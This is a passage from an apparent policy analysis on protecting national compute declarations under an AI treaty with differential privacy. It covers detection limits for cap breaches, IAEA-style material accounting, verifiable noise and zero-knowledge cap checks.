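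Webb and colleagues argue that a fixed percentage gives small establishments too little protection and large ones more than they need. For an ice-cream shop with three employees, 10 per cent is about a third of a person, so the shop has no protection. Disneyland Resort reports about 36,000 employees in Orange County, presumably rounded to the nearest thousand, and hiding the figure to within 10 per cent would blur it far more than that rounding does. Webb and colleagues prefer to treat two sizes as indistinguishable if their square roots are close. The table applies both methods to State A, with settings that give Facility 1 about the same protection under each.

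| Facility | True size | Range under percentage protection | Range under square-root protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 814 to 995 | 812 to 992 |
| 2 | 300 | 271 to 332 | 250 to 354 |
| 10 | 20 | 18 to 22 | 9 to 36 |

The argument for square roots depends on what an attacker can learn by other means. If someone estimates a company's employment by surveying a random sample of residents, the error grows with the square root of the company's size. But errors in outside estimates of data centres are roughly proportional to a site's size, so by Webb and colleagues' reasoning, percentage protection seems to fit compute declarations better than employment data.

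They tested two methods on real records for one US state in one quarter, obtained through an agreement with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The first adds noise to the square root of each published sum. The second makes a noisy estimate of every establishment's size, uses these estimates to set a probable upper limit on the size of the largest establishment in each group, and scales the noise to that limit. With a combined μ of 2.28, the first method understated the state's total employment by 6,198 jobs and the second by 118. With either method, all but the smallest groups were within 3 per cent of their true totals. On synthetic data for New Jersey and Rhode Island, noise that hid whole establishments made the data "fairly useless".

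The second method did so well on the state total because no employer dominated it. The synthetic New Jersey data, for example, contain 208,868 establishments. State A has only ten facilities, and Facility 1 dominates their total. At the settings in the table and a μ of 1, the first method would give State A's total an error of about 134, and the second would give it an error of at least 88. The test also covered only one quarter. If the bureau repeated it for 16 quarters with independent noise, the combined μ would rise from 2.28 to about 9.

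*Bayesian differential privacy for small counties and individual commodities* (Nandram, Benecha and Young, 2026) deals with agricultural totals for US counties, some of which have only a few farms and others very large ones. It builds Laplace noise into a statistical model of all the county totals in a state, so that data from other counties can help to estimate the total for a small one. A compute treaty with a handful of members would have few other totals to draw on.

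### Weaker protection for larger sites

Another approach openly gives large establishments less protection than small ones. In *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023) let the state publish a function that gives the maximum privacy loss for an establishment of any given size. Each operator can look up its own loss, but outsiders can't, because they don't know the operator's size. Seeman and colleagues measure the loss as ρ, which is μ²/2 for Gaussian noise.

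The publisher splits each large record into pieces no bigger than a set threshold and adds enough noise to hide one piece. A record's privacy loss grows with the square of its number of pieces. With a threshold of 100, State A's Facility 1 would be split into nine pieces and have 81 times the privacy loss of a site with one piece. Facilities 2 and 3, with three pieces each, would have nine times the loss, and Facilities 4 and 5, with two each, would have four times. The other five sites would have one piece each.

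On simulated data with a few very large records, Seeman and colleagues reached a median error of 10 per cent, while fewer than 1 per cent of records had a privacy loss above the basic level of 1. They also used synthetic business data from the US Census Bureau to compare splitting with standard noise, which first cut large values down to a limit. With each of the three limits they tried, most of the standard method's errors exceeded 5 per cent, their example of a strict target. Splitting gave far smaller errors. However, they tested only totals covering at least 100 establishments, and State A has only 10 facilities.

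Slides on the Census Bureau's business statistics, published by FCSM (a committee of US statistical agencies), also acknowledge that per-record protection is weaker than differential privacy. Webb and colleagues object that a government would find it hard to justify giving some businesses strictly weaker guarantees than others. The objection is stronger in a compute treaty, because a rival would most like to measure the site with the weakest guarantee.

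*Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024), by Finley and others, reduces the gap by transforming each total, for example with a logarithm, before adding noise, so that the loss rises more slowly with size. Webb and colleagues show that the choice of transformation matters. With one transformation that Finley's conditions allow, a reader could be almost certain that a small business had exactly five employees, but could tell only that a large one had between about 300 and 1,000.

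These definitions give different guarantees, but a given level of noise hides the same amount under any of them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 gives State A per-record protection with a threshold of 100, and a μ of 1 for any change of up to 11 per cent in Facility 1's size. Under either description, a rival with the outside estimates from the earlier example would know Facility 1's size to within ±130, as it did when it guessed the total from the cap.

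## Whether a noisy total can enforce a tight cap

In the worked example of the square-root method, State A published noisy totals of 2,228 in round 3 and 2,249 in round 4, both above its cap of 2,200, although it held only 2,180 and 2,200. The noise in round 4 has a standard deviation of about 204, so a state exactly at its cap would publish 2,249 or more about 40 per cent of the time, and the verifier would have little reason to accuse it. But a state that held 2,300 would publish a figure below the cap about 31 per cent of the time, and the verifier would have no reason to accuse it either.

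### The detection limit

A verifier that sees only noisy totals has to choose an alarm level and treat any total above it as a sign of a breach. It will sometimes accuse a state that kept to its cap (a false alarm) and sometimes clear a state that exceeded it (a missed breach). Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but increases missed breaches.

Differential privacy limits how well any alarm level can work. Compare a state exactly at its cap with the same state after it has added one protected item, such as a whole facility. The guarantee covers every set of published figures, including those that set off the alarm, so

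detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

With Laplace noise, δ is zero. At an epsilon of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the verifier catches the breach at most 2.718 × 5 = 13.6 per cent of the time. An alarm that went off at random in 5 per cent of rounds would catch it 5 per cent of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the figures that do not set off the alarm:

missed-breach rate ≥ (1 − false-alarm rate − δ) ÷ e^ε

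*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) combines the two limits to find the highest possible detection rate. The table gives this rate for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and δ = 0.

| Epsilon | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 4 | 98.3% |

The last entry comes from the limit on missed breaches, because the other limit would allow more than 100 per cent. According to *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025), differential privacy is equivalent to a limit of this kind on every possible test. A verifier therefore can't get around the limit by designing a better alarm, as long as the guarantee holds.

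If the noise protects any facility of up to 900, a state could exceed its cap by 900, or 41 per cent, and the verifier would catch it at most 13.6 per cent of the time. The noise that hides Facility 1 from a rival would also hide another facility like it from the verifier. With Laplace noise, the verifier would detect a breach 95 per cent of the time only if the state held about 6,345, nearly three times its cap. Raising epsilon to 4 would let the verifier catch the extra facility 98 per cent of the time, but a rival might then be able to detect Facility 1 just as reliably.

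### A smaller protected step

State A could instead protect only changes of up to 90, a tenth of Facility 1. At an epsilon of 1, Laplace noise then exceeds 207 in 5 per cent of rounds, so the alarm level has to be 207 above the cap. The verifier catches an excess of 207 half the time and an excess of 414 95 per cent of the time. The larger excess is 19 per cent of the cap and about the size of Facility 2 after its expansion, whereas State A's headroom in round 3 is 20.

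Better noise would not help much. Jain and colleagues use a lemma under which the epsilon for a change of several protected steps is the epsilon for one step multiplied by the number of steps. Webb and colleagues show that detecting a change 95 per cent of the time with 5 per cent false alarms requires an epsilon of at least log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If each step has an epsilon of 1, no method can detect a change of fewer than three steps at those rates. Three steps come to 270, or 12 per cent of the cap.

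Applying both limits one step at a time gives a stricter result. After two steps, the verifier misses at least 63.1 per cent of breaches. A third step can reduce that by at most a factor of 2.718, to 23.2 per cent, so the verifier can detect at most 76.8 per cent of breaches.

| Excess over the cap | Best possible detection rate | Detection rate with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
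| 180 | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| 270 | 76.8% | 75.1% |
| 360 | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| 450 | 96.9% | 96.6% |

No method with this guarantee can reach 95 per cent unless the excess is more than 360, or 16 per cent of the cap. Laplace noise is therefore close to the best possible.

The parties could also choose the noise level based on the size of the breach they want to detect. To detect an excess of 5 per cent of the cap, or 110, at the same error rates, State A would have to reduce the protected step to about 24. With so little noise, a rival that had outside estimates of all ten sites in round 1 would know Facility 1's size to within 110, compared with 107 if it had the exact total.

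### Who bears the safety margin

With a protected step of 90, the highest total that triggers a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time is always 414 below the lowest total that the verifier catches 95 per cent of the time. The parties can choose only where the cap falls within that gap.

| Alarm level | Highest total with at most 5% false alarms | Lowest total with 95% detection | Who bears the margin |
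|---|---|---|---|
| 2,407 | 2,200 | 2,614 | The rivals |
| 2,200 | 1,993 | 2,407 | Both sides |
| 1,993 | 1,786 | 2,200 | State A |

If the alarm level is 2,407, State A can use its full allowance, but its rivals have to accept that it could exceed that allowance by 207 and go undetected half the time. The extra chips would cost about $6.5 billion at the 2025 price. If the alarm level is 1,993, the verifier catches nearly every breach, but State A has to give up 414 of the 2,200 the treaty allows.

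Setting the alarm level at the cap itself would give State A a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in round 1, 21 per cent in round 2, 40 per cent in round 3 and 50 per cent in round 4. To keep the risk at 5 per cent, State A would have to hold no more than 1,993, slightly less than it held in round 1.

The margin depends on the protected step, not on the size of the cap, so if all members used the same step, a small state would lose a much larger share of its allowance than a large one. With a cap of 350 and the alarm level at the cap, the same 5 per cent rule would limit a state to 143.

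### False alarms over many rounds

With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per test, a state that is always at its cap has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^40) of at least one false alarm over 40 independent rounds, or ten years of quarterly declarations. A treaty with ten such members would reach 40 tests in its first year.

To keep the chance of any false alarm over 40 rounds at 5 per cent, the verifier would have to reduce the false-alarm rate in each round to about 0.13 per cent. With a protected step of 90, the alarm level would then be 537 above the cap, and an excess would have to reach 744, or 34 per cent of the cap, for the verifier to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

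The verifier could instead average the totals over several rounds, since a state that stays in breach exceeds its cap in every round. With fresh noise in each round, 12 rounds would let it detect a lasting excess of about 121. But a rival could average the same totals to learn about State A's facilities. If there is enough noise to hold the combined epsilon for the whole treaty at 1, the 13.6 per cent limit applies to all the rounds together, and averaging can't raise it.

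State A could also publish an alarm instead of totals. *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studies a monitor that must stay silent while a running count is below half of some threshold and raise an alarm by the time the count reaches the threshold. An established method does this with noisy tests and stops at the first alarm, so any number of silent rounds uses up no more privacy than a single test.

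But Cohen and colleagues prove that, at an epsilon of 0.1 and a very small δ, no method can do this reliably if the threshold is at most half the logarithm of the number of rounds. With base-2 logarithms, this rules out thresholds of up to two protected changes over 16 rounds, and up to five if State A declared every day for four years. The detection limit would also apply to a private alarm, since it covers anything a state publishes.

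### How nuclear inspectors handle measurement error

Nuclear inspectors have long had to judge whether a discrepancy is a measurement error or a theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first defines how much material matters. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It then compares what a plant should contain with what it does contain:

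material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In plants that handle powders and liquids, the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material rarely match because no measurement is exact. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel and 25 per cent for a separate waste store. Inspectors usually treat a discrepancy as significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations, depending on how many false alarms they will accept. The IAEA also recognises a form of cheating called "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), in which an operator removes material, keeps truthful records and hopes that the uncertainty will hide the loss. A state that exceeded its compute cap by less than the noise in its published total would be doing much the same.

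The IAEA once used a formula for the smallest loss its measurements could be expected to detect. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives it as 3.29 × the relative uncertainty × the amount of material that passes through the plant between inventories. The factor of 3.29 is the number of standard deviations needed for 95 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms. For the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, the physicist Marvin Miller calculated a smallest detectable loss of 246 kilograms a year, which is more than 30 significant quantities and about 3 per cent of the plant's yearly throughput. State A's position would be worse. With the square-root method, a protected step of 90 and 16 rounds, the worst standard deviation is 175, and 3.29 times that is 576, or 26 per cent of the cap.

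A compute treaty would need its own significant quantity. To set it, the parties would have to decide how much extra capacity would make a breakout dangerously faster, and then reject any noise that could hide that much. The MIRI draft's limit on training runs, 10^24 FLOP, is a poor guide because State A's permitted chips could perform that many operations in about eight minutes.

Lyman also describes how slowly inspectors resolved ambiguous alarms. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the plutonium stuck inside, but the operator resisted until the discrepancy became public. The operator then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and did not announce until November 1996 that less than 10 kilograms was still missing. Lyman argues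 that inspectors should accept more false alarms to improve their chance of detecting a diversion.

Under a compute cap, more false alarms would undermine the secrecy that the noise was supposed to give State A, because the obvious way to settle an alarm is to reveal the exact total. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a state that was always at its cap could expect to reveal its total about twice in ten years.

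### Who draws the noise

The discussion so far has assumed that the noise is added honestly. Suppose that State A holds 2,300, publishes 2,150 and blames the noise for the difference. With a protected step of 90, Laplace noise of −150 or lower occurs 9 per cent of the time, so the figure would look ordinary. State A could also refuse to reveal the noise, since anyone who knew it could subtract it and recover the true total. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call this a perfect alibi. Letting the verifier draw the noise would not work, because the verifier could then do the same.

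Biswas and Cormode's solution is to build the noise from many coin flips that neither side controls:

1. State A chooses a list of secret random bits, each 0 or 1. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to each one and proves that the bit really is 0 or 1.
2. State A and the verifier then generate a public coin flip for each bit. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides the result. The coin is fair as long as one side chose its number honestly.
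3. Wherever the public coin shows 1, the secret bit changes to its opposite. The noise is the number of ones in the final list, minus half the length of the list.
4. The commitments can be added together without opening them, so anyone can check that the published figure equals the committed total plus the noise.

State A can't steer the noise because it fixed its bits before it saw the public coins, and the verifier can't subtract the noise because it never sees the bits. Either side could still stop the procedure by refusing to reveal its number after seeing the other's. A treaty would therefore have to count a refusal as a violation; otherwise State A could abandon every draw it disliked.

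Coin flips are an inefficient source of noise under the formula that Biswas and Cormode use. Hiding a change of one unit in a count, at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, takes 1,451 coins and produces noise with a standard deviation of 19, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at the same epsilon. Biswas and Cormode also prove that, in any such scheme, either a state with unlimited computing power could falsify the noise or a rival with unlimited computing power could see through it.

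Verifiable noise would let the verifier confirm that State A drew its noise honestly, but it would not improve the detection limit. The verifier would still miss most breaches the size of the protected step.

### Checking the cap without noise

The simplest way to settle a false alarm without revealing the exact total is a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden total is at most 2,200. But if State A can provide this proof after an alarm, it can do so in every round, and the verifier then doesn't need the noisy total to enforce the cap. Members with a joint cap could make the same comparison with secure multiparty computation.

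With the proof, both error rates are close to zero even for a declared excess of one H100-equivalent, and State A can make the headroom as small as it likes. A refusal also becomes much easier to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a state has broken the rules if it won't cooperate with verification, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be unfair to a state flagged because of random noise, but reasonable if the state could easily prove its innocence.

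The IAEA treats countable objects in a similar way. If a facility handles only whole items, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result is a reason to investigate. Chips are countable too, so adding noise to the total creates uncertainty that inspectors wouldn't otherwise have. Clerical mistakes would still affect an exact check, so the parties might want to allow a small tolerance, which they could base on how often operators miscount. That margin would probably be much smaller than 414.

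The exact check can't be differentially private, because for a state at its cap, one more chip changes the answer with certainty. The US Census Bureau faced a similar problem when it published the exact 2020 national population alongside figures with added noise. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* explains that the guarantee then had to compare only versions of the data with the same number of people. For a compute cap, the guarantee would compare only lists of facilities that are both within the cap. The answer is "yes" for every such list, so the check adds nothing to epsilon.

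### What a noisy public figure is still good for

Even with an exact check on the cap, rivals would want an approximate total to compare with their own estimates. The noise does little harm here because those estimates are already poor. In the earlier example, the sum of a rival's estimates for State A's ten sites was uncertain by ±265. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the published total raises the uncertainty of the comparison only to ±283. Even a standard deviation of 175, the level needed over 16 rounds, raises it only to ±318. A state that left a large site out of its declaration would therefore run almost the same risk of exposure as if it had published the exact total.

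State A would have to prove that the noisy figure and the cap check both come from the same committed facility figures. Otherwise, it could prove that a false total was under the cap and publish a noisy version of the true one, or the reverse. When the noisy figure is above the cap, State A could publish the cap instead, so that the published figure never appears to contradict the proof. This reveals nothing extra, because anyone who has seen the proof could make the same correction.

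### What remains exposed

The proof and the noisy figure reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose State A publishes 2,249 in round 4, with a noise standard deviation of 100, and proves that its total is under its cap of 2,200. A rival with no other information can then rule out every total above the cap, which reduces its uncertainty from ±100 to about ±52. If State A published 2,000 in round 1, the proof would reduce the rival's uncertainty only to ±94. Publishing a noisy total with an exact proof therefore protects a state least when its total is close to its cap.

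This also affects what the rival learns about Facility 1. If the errors in its outside estimates are independent, the rival would know the site's size in round 4 to within 126 from an exact total and 143 from the noisy one. Adding the proof to the noisy total would reduce that 143 to roughly 132, so the noise would protect very little.

The proof doesn't cover facilities that a state leaves out of its declaration, and the noisy total, like an exact one, is only weak evidence that they exist. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task and suggest using whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as well as technical checks.

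The verifier would also lose its exact record of growth. If State A added fresh noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each total, the noise in the change between two totals would have a standard deviation of about 141, and the verifier would probably miss a shipment of 60 to a secret site. Chipmakers could instead enter their shipments into a joint computation that checks them against the growth in State A's hidden total and returns only "match" or "no match". But if a country had shipped 60 to State A in round 3 and its government knew that there were no other suppliers or retirements, a "match" would tell that government that State A's total had risen by exactly 60. If satellite images then showed only one new site, the government would know Facility 11's size, just as it would have from the exact totals.
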